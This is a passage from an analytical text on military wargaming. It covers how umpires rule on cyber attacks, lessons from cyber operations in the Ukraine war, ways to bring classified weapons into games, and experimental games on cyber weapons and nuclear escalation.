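*Pathologies of Obfuscation* (Atlantic Council, 2021), by Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter of the Naval War College, argues that networks change too fast, and knowledge of cyber weapons is too scattered, for a table of outcomes. Players in a Pacific naval game can take for granted that the ocean will behave as it did last time, but players in a cyber game can't assume the same of networks. The college ran games about attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and banking, in 2017 and 2019. Between the two, financial firms moved rapidly to cloud computing, which means renting computers in another company's data centres. A 2017 estimate of how hard it was to break into a bank's own servers would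 already have been partly out of date by 2019.

Schechter notes in *Wargaming Cyber Security* (2020) that a single patch, an update that repairs a software flaw, may overturn important assumptions about a target. An attack also gives its victim a reason to install one. *Wargaming Cybersecurity* (2018), an article from the operations research society INFORMS, contrasts cyber weapons, which often fail after their first use, with artillery shells, which work equally well no matter how many have been fired. In *Wargaming Design for Cyber Warfare*, Wang therefore wants a cyber weapon's values to change quickly during play. If the odds in an adjudication table stayed the same throughout the game, Red could repeat one successful attack every move.

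The data that exists is spread among people with reasons not to share it freely. Security companies hold detailed records of attacks on their clients, armed forces classify theirs, and criminals sell what they know. ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists the techniques attackers use, but data on how well offensive tools work is scarce. Kollars and Schechter conclude that players will distrust any database of cyber effects. Wang points out that wargamers also have no agreed unit of damage. A network can be slow, unreliable or leaking secrets, whereas a tank is usually either working or destroyed.

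Timing is another problem. Breaking into a well-run network can take months, and Lieutenant Colonel Michael Bond of the US Air Force told INFORMS that it is senseless to play an action that takes weeks in a game that covers days. Wang describes the 2024 final of China's national wargaming competition, which included cyber and electronic warfare but covered only two and a half hours of game time. In a game that short, players can use break-ins made before the war but can't attempt new ones. Players scored points for destroying weapons, so disrupting a network was worth something only if it helped them do that.

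### The infrastructure games of 2017 and 2019

The designers of the Naval War College's 2017 game avoided most of these problems by deciding in advance that the attacks would work. About 125 people from companies and government took part (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017, *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017*). The designers wanted to know when a cyber attack becomes a matter of national security and when the armed forces should get involved.

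The designers planned 66 attacks, 33 for each of two days, and introduced them as injects. The effects had four levels: virtual, physical damage, loss of life and nuclear. The designers left out combinations of industry and effect that players would find unbelievable, so only the nuclear industry suffered a nuclear effect. They also withdrew some later attacks that players' actions had made unlikely. To keep attention on the response, they told players who was attacking, though they acknowledge that victims of real attacks rarely know this for certain.

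Ed McGrady, a veteran designer of games for the US Navy, recommended much the same approach in INFORMS. He thinks that whether an attack works is a question for engineers, and that a game should assume it succeeds and test the response.

This design let Schneider and colleagues compare what players said with what they did. In discussion, players said that any death from a cyber attack would make it a national security incident. But their actions after deadly attacks did not differ significantly from their actions after milder ones. Only nuclear effects clearly changed what they did. Only 7 to 8% of those surveyed called attacks that closed the banks and stock markets national security incidents. The designers called their method quasi-experimental, and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* later reported a quasi-experimental cyber game with 580 players.

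The designers decided that the attacks would succeed, so the game is not evidence that anyone could carry out 33 of them at once, though a player could easily leave thinking it is. Schechter warns that games in which cyber attacks are always catastrophic give people a skewed view of such attacks, and that some sponsors use these games to sell a product or a programme.

In the 2019 game, players launched attacks themselves. The Naval War College's *Defend Forward* (2019) describes two days of play with more than 100 participants, who represented the Blue and Red governments and eight Blue companies in finance and electricity. The first of the three moves covered 180 days and the others 30 days each, which left time for slow operations.

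Each government received a menu of operations already under way, six for Blue and fourteen for Red. One entry gave Red access to the control systems of power stations near Blue's bases, with a low chance of detection and a moderate chance that Blue could identify the culprit. If Red used this access, the damage would last days to weeks. In another, Red had planted a flaw in a component of Blue's new fighter aircraft, but nobody knew whether the flaw would work. Players wrote down which capability they were using, for what and why. Experts in the white cell then decided what happened and reported back between moves.

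A menu like this gives players realistic choices without technical detail, but it leaves the umpires to decide what "low" means. Red's access survives all three moves 73% of the time (0.9 cubed) if "low" means a 10% chance of detection per move, but only 34% of the time if it means 30%. The menu also gave no time period for the risk, and "low" should mean something different in a 180-day move than in a 30-day one.

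The game's main finding didn't depend much on such odds. Company players supported operations that would weaken Red's ability to hack them. They were uneasy when Blue attacked infrastructure in Red and in Blue's ally Green, because the attacks could hurt consumer confidence and world markets. The Naval War College acknowledges that the game can't show whether Blue's strategy would work against a real adversary.

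### Binary, staged and graded rulings

Suppose Red attacks the software that schedules Blue's supply trains, and an umpire puts the chance of success at 42%. The quickest way to rule is to roll a hundred-sided die. A roll of 42 or less stops the trains, and anything higher does nothing. Neither side can tell from the roll why the attack failed or what Blue might have noticed. An hour-long outage also counts the same as a month-long one.

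Staged adjudication of the same attack might use these illustrative figures.

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red gains access to the network | 0.7 | 70% | Blue may notice the attempt |
| The flaw Red needs is still open | 0.8 | 56% | Red is inside, but its tool is useless |
| The payload, the code that does the damage, works | 0.75 | 42% | Blue may find the malware and study it |
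| Blue fails to recover in time | 0.5 | 21% | The trains stop briefly, then run again |

The attack has some effect 42% of the time, as in the binary roll, but half of those cases are short interruptions, so the chance of a lasting stoppage is 21%. Bond told INFORMS about a similar scheme, called a "bowtie", in which a series of steps narrows to the incident and the possible consequences spread out from it.

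Steps also let players improve their odds. Blue, for example, can install patches or practise running trains without the software. A player who disagrees with the ruling can dispute one number instead of all of them.

Staging requires four guesses instead of one, and errors in the same direction compound. If every chance in the table is really 0.1 lower, the chance of a lasting stoppage is 11%. If every chance is 0.1 higher, it is 37%. Staging makes a ruling easier to inspect but not necessarily more accurate, and an umpire with hundreds of orders may not have time for it.

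Graded outcomes deal with the all-or-nothing result. Suppose stopping the trains completely is worth 100 points of damage. A binary roll at 42% gives an average of 42 points and a standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, of 49. The umpire could instead use these odds:

| Damage | Chance |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 12% |
| 50 points | 50% |
| 25 points | 20% |
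| None | 18% |

The average is still 42 points (12 + 25 + 5), but the standard deviation falls to about 28, so one extreme result is less likely to dominate the rest of the game.

But the graded table gives Red an 82% chance of doing some damage, while the four steps in the staged example give 42%. An umpire who switches to the graded table just to make the game less volatile also makes the attack about twice as likely to succeed. Grading is justified if partial damage is common, as it may be when an attack hits hundreds of computers and some of them resist, but not if the attack depends on a single flaw that is either open or closed.

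Grades can also describe different kinds of result. Mouat's slides for Professional Wargaming, *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, list politics, morale and cyber among things that can't be measured. For uncertain actions in general, they divide success into "normal", "culminating" and "unfortunate", and failure into "common failure", "defeat" and "disaster". Unfortunate success suits cyber attacks because they can spread beyond their targets. Schneider and colleagues note that in 2017 the Petya malware hit Ukrainian banks and power companies but also disrupted Danish transport and American drug manufacturing. An umpire who recorded only whether the Ukrainian targets were disrupted would have missed much of the damage.

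### Points, cards and conversation

Some games give each side a budget of cyber points instead of setting odds for individual attacks. The Rapid Campaign Analysis Tool, which the British military uses, works this way. In Curry's example, reconnaissance takes one point and disabling an enemy air-defence radar takes three. This system is fast and easy to learn, but players can come to think of cyber attacks as being like ammunition, available whenever they have enough points.

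Curry prefers capability cards. Each card describes one attack with up to ten attributes, including how it gets in, what it is meant to do, how likely the defender is to notice it, how long it lasts and whom else it might harm. Players also see what political or legal permission they need and how far the attack might escalate the conflict. Kollars and Schechter have seen similar "spell cards" in several games, along with increasingly sophisticated menus. They advise leaving out fine technical detail, so that beginners feel able to play and experts have less to argue about.

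Cards can also represent how attacks expire. In Curry's account, an attacker starts a war with a hand of cards and loses some of them as the defender changes passwords, installs patches and finds hidden malware. If a fifth of the cards became useless every week, a hand of ten would shrink to about four in a month. New cards would arrive slowly, because designing an attack on a particular system takes time.

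A 2025 game about a war in Korea shows how a card-like ruling works in play. North Korea hinted that it could do little more than overload websites with traffic, and its opponents prepared for that. North Korea then activated malware hidden in South Korean and Japanese military servers. This gave it a bonus on combat rolls while its opponents cleaned their computers. They could have found the malware earlier if they had searched for it and rolled well. The size of the bonus was a design choice, so the game can't show how much such an attack would help an army. The players' mistake of preparing only for the attack they had seen before is more informative.

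Good cards take time and experts to write, and a card can make weak evidence look solid. For Curry's "historical precedent" attribute, a designer might cite Israel's 2007 air strike on Syria, in which hackers reportedly used a hidden "kill switch" to turn off Syrian radars, though neither government has confirmed this. Cards and menus can also limit players' thinking to the listed options. Curry noticed that some players imagined cyber weapons could be kept in a digital warehouse for years until a war, when one routine update could have made them useless.

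In *Then What?*, Rubel suggests the simpler option of talking about subjects that nobody understands well enough to simulate or reduce to a rule. In a series of Naval War College games about deterrence, cyber experts advised the umpires on how cyber attacks might affect each move. The umpires could then consider details that no table covered.

This is free adjudication, which depends on the individual expert, and cyber experts tend to know only one part of the field well. Kollars and Schechter warn that a game may need a white cell full of specialists, many of them idle, or the white cell will have to make up data on the spot. They still recommend open discussion between umpires and players, provided everyone knows how the rulings are made. Free adjudication is easiest to justify when cyber attacks are a small part of a larger game.

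### The payoff matrix

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory took nearly the opposite approach and wrote every guess down as a number. *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (Colbert, Kott and Knachel, 2018) treats a network as a series of layers between the attacker and the target. The chance of reaching the target is the product of the chances of getting through each layer. The attacker's expected gain is that chance times the value of the target, minus the cost of the attack.

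In their introductory example, a criminal group will earn $50,000 if it breaks into the controls of a munitions plant. A noisy attack costs $5,000 and has a 90% chance of passing the outer layer of defenses, but it alerts the defenders, which leaves a 10% chance of passing the inner layer. The expected result is $50,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 − $5,000, a loss of $500. A stealthy attack costs $15,000 and has the same 90% chance at the outer layer, but an 80% chance at the inner one. Its expected gain is $50,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 − $15,000, or $21,000, so the group should choose the stealthy attack.

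The researchers applied the method to a table-top game about an imaginary food factory. Red proposed five attacks and Blue proposed fifteen protective measures. Blue could adopt or skip each measure, which made 2^15, or 32,768, possible defences. The analysis kept four of them, plus the option of doing nothing. The payoffs, which show what each side gains for each pairing of attack and defence, imply that the target was worth $1 million, although the accompanying text gives its value as $100,000.

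The researchers then looked for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. They found none when the players took money into account, but they found one when the players considered only the chance of a break-in. In that equilibrium, Red would infect a device such as a computer mouse, Blue would choose its most expensive defence, and Red would succeed 25% of the time.

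The method made both teams state their assumptions. It also showed that one of Red's attacks was almost always worse than another, so Red could drop it or check whether an estimate was wrong. But experts estimated the numbers, and Colbert and colleagues warn that such estimates can be expensive to collect, subjective and inconsistent. Both sides also had to know each other's options and costs, which removes the surprise that many real attacks depend on. The matrix covers only the opening choice, and players would have to recalculate it after each break-in.

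Multiplying the chances at each layer can mislead. In an attack through the factory's Wi-Fi, one of Blue's sensors halved Red's chances at each of three layers, so the researchers multiplied Red's overall chance by 0.5 cubed, or 0.125. That is correct if the sensor has an independent chance of spotting Red at every layer. If the sensor would always spot this kind of intruder or always miss it, the right multiplier is 0.5. Red's chance against the strongest defence then rises from 8% to about 32%, which is better than the 25% for the infected mouse, and the equilibrium moves to a different attack. The same doubt applies to any ruling made in stages, because the stages may not be independent. A company slow to install patches, for example, may also be slow to recover.

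### The wartime record since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave umpires a long war to compare with their assumptions. About an hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers attacked a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces. They got in through a misconfigured remote-access system, reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory.

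| Attack | Immediate effect | Recovery | Known effect on the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems stopped working | Weeks for some users, who needed new modems | Disputed |
| Electrical substations, April 2022 | Ukraine said it had stopped the attack | Little or none needed, by that account | None known |
| Electrical substation, October 2022 | A power cut | Duration not made public | Hard to separate from missile strikes on the same day |
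| Kyivstar mobile network, December 2023 | About 24 million customers lost service | Days | Small, according to Ukraine's security service |

Games most often exaggerate cyber attacks by treating a successful one as decisive. The Viasat attack succeeded technically at every step, but Ukraine's government and army kept working. The Kyivstar attack disrupted civilian life across the country without stopping the army. Losing a communications link in the first hours of an invasion could still be very serious for a force without a backup, so an umpire who rules that an attack has disabled the modems also has to ask what other radios and telephone lines the troops have.

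A second assumption, that attackers strike hardest at the start and then run short of options, fits the evidence better. Curry argues that attackers have to use their best tools early because defenders soon improve their networks. The Viasat attack matches that pattern. But the hackers who shut down Kyivstar had been inside its systems since at least May 2023, according to Ukraine's security service, and may have first broken in more than a year after the invasion. A game in which Red's cyber capabilities only shrink would therefore be wrong for a long war, even more so if attackers use AI to prepare new attacks faster.

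Two-sided games also tend to leave out third parties. The Viasat attack cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, although they kept generating electricity. Microsoft and other companies helped Ukraine move government systems to the cloud. Curry thinks this saved the state from severe disruption, because Russia could otherwise have crippled it by striking a few data centres. An umpire who gives Blue only its own government's defenders would have left out the companies' help. The 2017 and 2019 games did include private companies, which is one of their strengths.

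### What public attacks can show

A publicly known attack is good evidence that such an attack is possible. After the Viasat attack, no player can reasonably object that hackers could never disable thousands of modems at once. Public cases also give umpires rough figures for how long hackers wait inside a network and how long victims take to recover, which help with a staged ruling.

Public reports of cyber attacks can't show how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose hackers make 100 attempts, and 42 have an effect. If the public hears about 30 of the successes and only six of the failures, the apparent success rate is 30 out of 36, or 83%. If victims hide most successes and announce the attacks they stop, the public might hear about 10 successes and 30 failures, for an apparent rate of 25%. Outsiders don't know which case is closer to the truth. Gomez and Whyte (2020), in *Cyber Wargaming*,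 see this secrecy as a basic limit on research that relies on observed operations.

Even a well-known attack can be hard to score. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, called the Viasat attack a huge loss of communications in March 2022, but said later that year that the army had used the service mainly as a backup. The security company Mandiant publicly described the hack that caused the October 2022 power cut only about 13 months afterwards, so a table compiled before then would have left it out.

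An attack may also do much less damage than the attackers intended. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. A year later they caused a shorter blackout in Kyiv with malware that was also meant to disable safety equipment, which could have led to lasting damage when engineers restored the power. The attempt to disable the equipment failed because the malware contained wrong network addresses. An umpire who looked only at the length of the blackout would underestimate what the malware could do with the right addresses. Curry describes the two attacks as one, but the point about chance still holds.

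Some published figures are wrong. Curry repeats a claim that a hacked targeting app helped Russia to destroy a large share of Ukraine's artillery in 2014 and 2015. The security company CrowdStrike made the claim in 2016, saying that Ukraine had lost more than 80% of one type of howitzer. It cut that figure to between 15 and 20% a few months later, and Ukraine's defence ministry denied that hacking had caused the losses. A capability card that used the first figure would have stayed wrong unless someone noticed the correction.

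Curry tries to make up for the thin record by replaying past cyber conflicts many times with different players, including IT staff, academics and professional hackers. The replays are good for identifying gaps in knowledge, such as how long it takes to build malware for a particular power station. They are weaker evidence for general lessons. If the rules make attacks expire soon after a war begins, players will learn to attack early, and the games will seem to confirm what the designer already believed.

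## Secret capabilities, 2001 to the present

Some of the data missing from public accounts of cyber attacks exists in classified files that most wargamers may not open. The United States classifies military information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and puts much of its intelligence into further compartments. It can also set up a special access programme, which restricts a project to named people, in addition to the ordinary clearance requirements. Kollars and Schechter note in their Atlantic Council paper that the Pentagon keeps its cyber data in separate programmes of this kind, so an umpire who knows exactly how one tool works may know nothing about another.

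This leaves a game's designer with two bad options. Suppose Blue has a secret device for jamming satellite signals. If the game omits it, Blue may lose a battle it would win in a real war, and the sponsor may spend money on a problem the jammer has already solved. If the game includes it, only people cleared for the jammer can play, umpire or read the report, and many of them may have helped build it. Designers of games about AI face the same choice when a laboratory has not released its strongest model.

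In *Defense Analysis* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a wargame whose staff could not rule properly on the players' moves. An outside research centre ran the game, and its staff lacked knowledge of certain underwater capabilities that were vital to it. Pentagon officials also told GAO that poor access to secret data makes outcomes less realistic and leads participants to flawed conclusions. This evidence comes from interviews, some with officials whose own organisations run wargames, and GAO did not compare the same game with and without the secret data.

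Wargamers have four main ways to bring a secret weapon into a game.

| Method | Who knows the real weapon | Who can challenge a ruling on it | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notional stand-in | The designers who set its values | Everyone, but only on the invented values | The weapon's performance, if the stand-in is too similar |
| Separate cleared cell | The cell's players and umpire | Members of the cell | The weapon's existence, from the timing of its effects |
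| Umpires divided by clearance | Some of the umpires | Other umpires with the same clearance | A hint of something secret, if a ruling makes no sense without it |
| Whole game at a higher level | Everyone in the room | Everyone in the room | Little through the rulings, but more people now know the secret |

### Notional stand-ins

A stand-in is an invented weapon with roughly the same effect as the secret one. A designer who knows that Blue's jammer works for six hours at a time might give players a fictional "Device A" that works for four. Players can argue about Device A freely, but they can't tell whether its figures resemble the real ones. If the figures are very close, the rules give away the jammer's performance, and if they are far off, the game misleads players about what the jammer can do.

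The designer can reduce this problem with sensitivity runs at values below and above the true one, such as two hours and twelve hours. If the outcome changes, analysts with security clearances know which figure to check.

Schriever 2025, the US Space Force's two-week game that August, included five "notional technologies". *Schriever Wargame 2025 strengthens international partnerships, shapes future space operations* (Sanes, 2025) describes these as hypothetical future capabilities for testing decisions and finding gaps in how countries share data. There is no public sign that they stood in for real secret weapons. The Space Force still kept their details secret, so inventing a capability doesn't always make it easier to talk about. Breaking Defense's *2025 Schriever space wargame last to be planned unilaterally by US* (2025) explains that the United States and its nine partners had no common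 guide to what was classified, and that some newer partners wanted to protect things the Americans would have discussed openly.

### A separate cleared cell

In this method, a small group in another room knows about the secret weapon, decides whether to use it, and tells the people in the main game only what happens as a result. The Air Force Wargaming Institute (AFWI), which hosted Schriever 2025, can run all or part of its building as a classified space.

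Suppose everyone in the main game has a Secret clearance, but Blue's jammer belongs to a special access programme. Red's missile ships receive a Blue convoy's position by satellite, in reports that are normally two minutes old. The cell decides to jam the satellite. Its umpire gives the jammer an 80% chance of reaching the satellite and a 75% chance of then working, or 60% overall. The roll succeeds. The cell tells the main umpires only that Red's satellite link is down from 04:00 to 10:00.

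The main umpires then decide that, as a result, Red's ships must use a slower radio network, so the position reports are 40 minutes old instead of two. A convoy travelling at 15 knots moves ten nautical miles in 40 minutes, compared with half a mile in two, so the umpires rule that Red's missiles miss.

| Group | What it learns | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared cell | The jammer worked for six hours | The jammer saved the convoy |
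| Main umpires | Red's link is down for six hours | Something secret, or an inject, caused it |
| Red's players | Their link has stopped working | A fault, a solar storm, hackers or jamming |
| Blue's other players | Red's missiles missed | Their own decoys worked |

A Red player can dispute the 40-minute delay but not the 60% figure, because Red doesn't know there was a roll. If the 75% figure came from the jammer's manufacturer, only the people in the cell could object to it. Red's confusion about the cause is at least realistic.

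Blue's mistaken belief about the decoys is more harmful, because an analyst without access to the cell could recommend buying more of them. Someone cleared for the jammer therefore has to check the report's conclusions before the sponsor acts on them, and may have to delete a recommendation without being able to tell its author why.

Red's players may also work out that the jammer exists. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that Blue has one, and expect an important link to fail in 60% of moves with a jammer and 5% without. After one failure, their estimate should rise to 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 57%. A second failure raises it to 94%. Control can hide the jammer by adding unrelated faults. If players expect links to fail in 20% of moves even without a jammer, two failures raise their estimate only to 50%. But the extra faults make everyone's communications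 less reliable than they would be in a war.

Schriever 2025 had a special access cell, although its stated purpose was broader. Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt, the Space Force's chief operations officer, said as the game began that the United States and close allies would use the cell to compare their secret programmes. C4ISRNET reports that Burt named Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as partners. Burt hoped the cell would also suggest ways to share such information outside the game, because allies can't plan future forces together without discussing what those forces will have. Burt acknowledged some resistance to sharing. No public account explains whether the cell passed any effects to the main game or how anyone ruled on them, so the cell is weak evidence about how well this method works.

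Some programmes may not need a cell. The Space Force used to label each new satellite or technology programme either unclassified or special access, with nothing in between. The Pentagon rewrote that policy in January 2024, but Burt said the service was still working through its old labels. In *Excessive Classification*, Sokolski (2023) blames over-classification partly on officials' fear of releasing something by accident. If the jammer had only needed to be Secret, everyone in the example could have known about it, and nobody would have credited the decoys with its effects.

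### Umpires divided by clearance

The players can also all work at one classification level while the umpires are separated by clearance. Umpires at the Naval War College normally share a room, but Burns and colleagues report that the classification of some games forces the college to separate them. In the jammer example, an umpire cleared for the device would apply its effects out of sight and give the other umpires the result. No player would decide to use the jammer, so the umpire would have to guess when Blue's commanders would use it. This gives umpires more power, and Downes-Martin thought they already had too much.

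Separation also stops umpires from discussing their rulings. Suppose Blue has a secret communications satellite that uses the same frequencies as the jammer, and a different umpire is cleared for each. Each umpire may rule that the device they know about works, even though the jammer would block Blue's own satellite. With six secret programmes, there are 15 pairs that might interfere, and an umpire cleared for only one programme can't check any of them. A lead umpire cleared for all six could check every pair, but nobody else could review the lead umpire's rulings.

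These limits seem to affect anti-submarine warfare especially. Speakers at the college's 2022 forum said that classification makes it harder to adjudicate, but the forum was unclassified, which limited how much they could explain.

### A higher classification for everyone

If everyone in the game has the necessary clearance, players and umpires can discuss the weapon openly, but the designer still has to choose a classification level. The college runs its Halsey games, with their open tables, at Secret level. The drawback is that more highly classified sources may contain more detailed and accurate information about the enemy's intentions and capabilities. The tables draw on sources at several levels, so a player might be able to see a number without being allowed to read the study behind it.

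US Space Command, which runs American military operations in space, chose a much higher classification level for a series of four games with private companies in 2026. The first, on 23 March, was about a nuclear weapon exploding in orbit. American officials say Russia is developing such a weapon, which Russia denies. According to the invitation (U.S. Space Command, 2026), everyone attending needed a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. The day's sessions ran backwards from the detonation to the period before it, then the first warning, and finally present conditions. Because the game started with the detonation, nobody had to rule on whether the weapon would work. The designers of the 2017 infrastructure game had similarly assumed that their cyber attacks would succeed.

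Reports differ on how many companies took part. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Command to Launch Wargame Series for Industry* gave 25 a few days beforehand, while Erwin (2026), in *Space Command classified wargame to include 50 commercial players*, expected nearly 50. The command's news release after the game, Burns's *USSPACECOM executes inaugural APOLLO INSIGHT commercial integration wargame series* (2026), gave 62 companies and 175 people. The figure of 62 companies is probably right. SatNews (2026) reports that 91 companies sent 225 people to the second game, on 24 June, and that 37 of the companies were new since March. The other 54 had apparently attended the first game, which is more than either early figure.

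A highly classified game can therefore still be large, but its classification limits who can take part. For the June game, U.S. Space Command accepted proof of a company's clearances only from the government agency that held them. A start-up without cleared staff could not take part. A Top Secret clearance also gives no automatic access to special access programmes, so Blue's jammer could have been left out of these games too.

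Major General Sam Keener, who oversees training at the command, said the classified setting would let the military and companies tell each other things they ordinarily don't. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check the result. Defense One's *A Russian space nuke was focus of US wargame, Space Command says* (2026) notes that the command did not disclose the March game's findings. The public praise comes from participants quoted in the command's own release, one of whom said they were eager to be part of the solution. Companies that advise on a threat may also hope to sell the remedy. Officials at one military command told GAO that a game run by an aerospace contractor left them wondering whether the company was using it to promote its own systems.

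A shortage of secure rooms is another constraint. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told GAO that the shortage severely limited its most highly classified games. The laboratory expected a new $79 million centre in Virginia to double the number of wargames it could run.

### Criticism and disclosure

Secrecy meant to protect a weapon can also shield weak assumptions from criticism. Van Riper's criticism of Blue's missile defences in Millennium Challenge, for example, became public two decades too late to affect the decisions that followed.

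Suppose a table contains a serious error, and each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of spotting it. Ten reviewers would find it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), but two would find it only 36% of the time. Cleared reviewers know more and may be better at this, but two of them would each need about a 67% chance to do as well as the ten. That is a lot to expect if both work on the weapon and share its developers' assumptions.

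A similar concern led researchers to build an open wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), a report for the research institute CSIS, argues that public debate lacks a firm basis because the public can't examine classified games. Anyone can question the rules of an open game, but its designers can't include weapons they don't know about. The report discusses why its results differ from those of classified Pentagon games. Outsiders can't tell how much of such a difference comes from better data in the classified games and how much from worse assumptions.

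Disclosure also does real harm. If Red learns which frequencies Blue's jammer covers, it can switch to others, and the jammer may be useless before the war begins. Even a report that never mentions the jammer can help Red, for example by revealing which satellite Blue can't fight without. The harm is likely to be worst for cyber tools, because a single patch can defeat them. A piece published by INFORMS nevertheless called for more unclassified cyber games, because classification keeps out experts from universities and business.

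Sponsors can often publish how umpires ruled, and which assumptions changed the outcome, without revealing the secret figures. GAO reports that the Marine Corps plans to release unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days. Such reports will help critics only if they describe the method. *Opportunities for Including the Information Environment in U.S. Marine Corps Wargames*, a 2020 RAND study, found that reports on games about information warfare often lack the detail needed for independent evaluation, and that many are not public.

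People with clearances have trouble finding results too. The Pentagon's central wargame repository accepts nothing above Secret, so reports on games like Space Command's can't go into it. Most organisations don't have to contribute, and several service officials told GAO they hadn't known the repository existed. The Army, Navy and other bodies keep their own systems, which GAO found were not properly linked. An umpire may repeat a mistake that another office has already found. GAO recommended a master calendar of games and a common approach to sharing this data. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still listed those recommendations as open in December 2025.

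The independent review board that Downes-Martin's working group proposed could help with secret games if its members had the right clearances. Adding four independent reviewers to the two in the example would raise the chance of finding the error from 36% to 74%. Four more people would then know about the jammer, which seems a modest risk when a sponsor is about to spend heavily based on the result.

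## Wargames run as experiments, 2017–2023

A designer who can't find out how well a secret or untested weapon works can still study what people would do if they had it. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at the Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, ran games that did this. They decided in advance what a technology did, gave it to some players and not to others, and compared how the groups behaved. Nobody had to estimate the technology's real effect during play, which is especially hard to do for cyber attacks.

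The 2017 infrastructure game was an early step towards running wargames as experiments. According to War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*, its designers put the attacks in random order so that a steady build-up would not push players towards escalation. They also changed the attacker from a state on the first day to a non-state group on the second. But players had probably already spent a day facing the state, so a difference in their answers could be due to practice rather than the type of attacker.

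A full experiment avoids this problem by assigning players to groups at random, starting every group from the same position and changing one thing between them. It also needs many repetitions. If umpires judged each run afresh, a difference between groups might come from the rulings instead of the technology. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, give this as a reason for replacing the white cell with fixed rules, which also let them run hundreds of games online.

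### A cyber weapon against nuclear forces

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a wargame to find out whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. The game, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players in 115 teams, with sessions at locations including the Naval War College, Stanford, and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". Its rival, "Other State", was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in part of Our State and sent in security forces. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 possible actions, and every player filled in a survey. The game had no umpire or opposing team, and a team's first plan did not affect the second crisis, so every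 team that played both crises faced the same two situations.

The designers randomly assigned each team to have an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a way to attack the system through which Other State's leaders controlled their nuclear weapons. The designers told teams with the exploit that it had a "high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, but that nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last. Teams with the vulnerability learned that Other State had the same kind of exploit against them. The designers used nearly identical wording to describe the exploit and the vulnerability.

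The games tested three hypotheses. If uncertainty causes fear, teams with a vulnerability should be the quickest to use nuclear weapons, before they lose the ability to launch. If uncertainty causes caution, those teams should hold back. If the danger is misplaced confidence, teams with an exploit should be the most aggressive, especially in counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them.

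| Group | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had an exploit. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly nine teams. The chance that all nine would have an exploit if exploits made no difference is 0.5 to the ninth power, or about one in 500, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck could easily explain the gap between 21% and 11%, which is about six teams against three. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first crisis is also weak evidence. Across the combined groups, the alert rate was about 40% with an exploit and 28% without, a difference of 12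 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17.

The results do not support the idea that fear of a cyber attack leads to nuclear first use. No team cited its vulnerability in its plan as the reason for using nuclear weapons, and in the second crisis the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert. On those teams, 60% of players in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would launch.

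But the vulnerability led some teams to take other risks. They planned to let lower-level commanders decide whether to launch, or to automate the launch, so that an attack on the leaders' communications could not prevent it. One team authorised commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons in response to a successful cyber attack alone. Such arrangements make an accidental launch more likely, but the game ended once teams had made their plans, so no accidental launch could occur in it.

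In the second crisis, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks. Twenty relied on cyber attacks, 19 combined cyber attacks with other means, such as air strikes, and four used only other means. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer conclude that overconfidence in the exploit encouraged teams to attack. The exploit clearly attracted players, but they may not have been overconfident, because the designers had told them it would probably work. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. Just over 30% of them wrote one into their second plan, although the designers had told them they had no access to Other State's system.

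### SIGNAL

In the game described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, teams planned against an opponent that never made a move. In SIGNAL, three players compete and can retaliate against each other. Researchers at Berkeley and Sandia developed the game to study whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which do less damage or a different kind of damage, make nuclear war more likely. Supporters of these weapons argue that they make deterrence more believable, while critics fear that leaders will find them easier to use.

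The players run three imaginary countries, Green, Purple and Orange, on a map of hexagons. They score points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their own territory. In each of five rounds, they first place tokens on possible targets and lay action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is nuclear, conventional or for building, but not exactly what it does. Players can bluff, threaten and bargain before taking turns to carry out their actions.

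The rules reduce each weapon to a simple effect. A high-yield nuclear weapon permanently destroys six hexagons, and a low-yield one destroys one. An electromagnetic pulse weapon, which damages electronics, disables the infrastructure on one hexagon for one round. A cyber attack also disables infrastructure temporarily, which gives players a non-nuclear alternative. Conventional attacks can fail on a random draw, but a high-yield weapon always destroys its main target.

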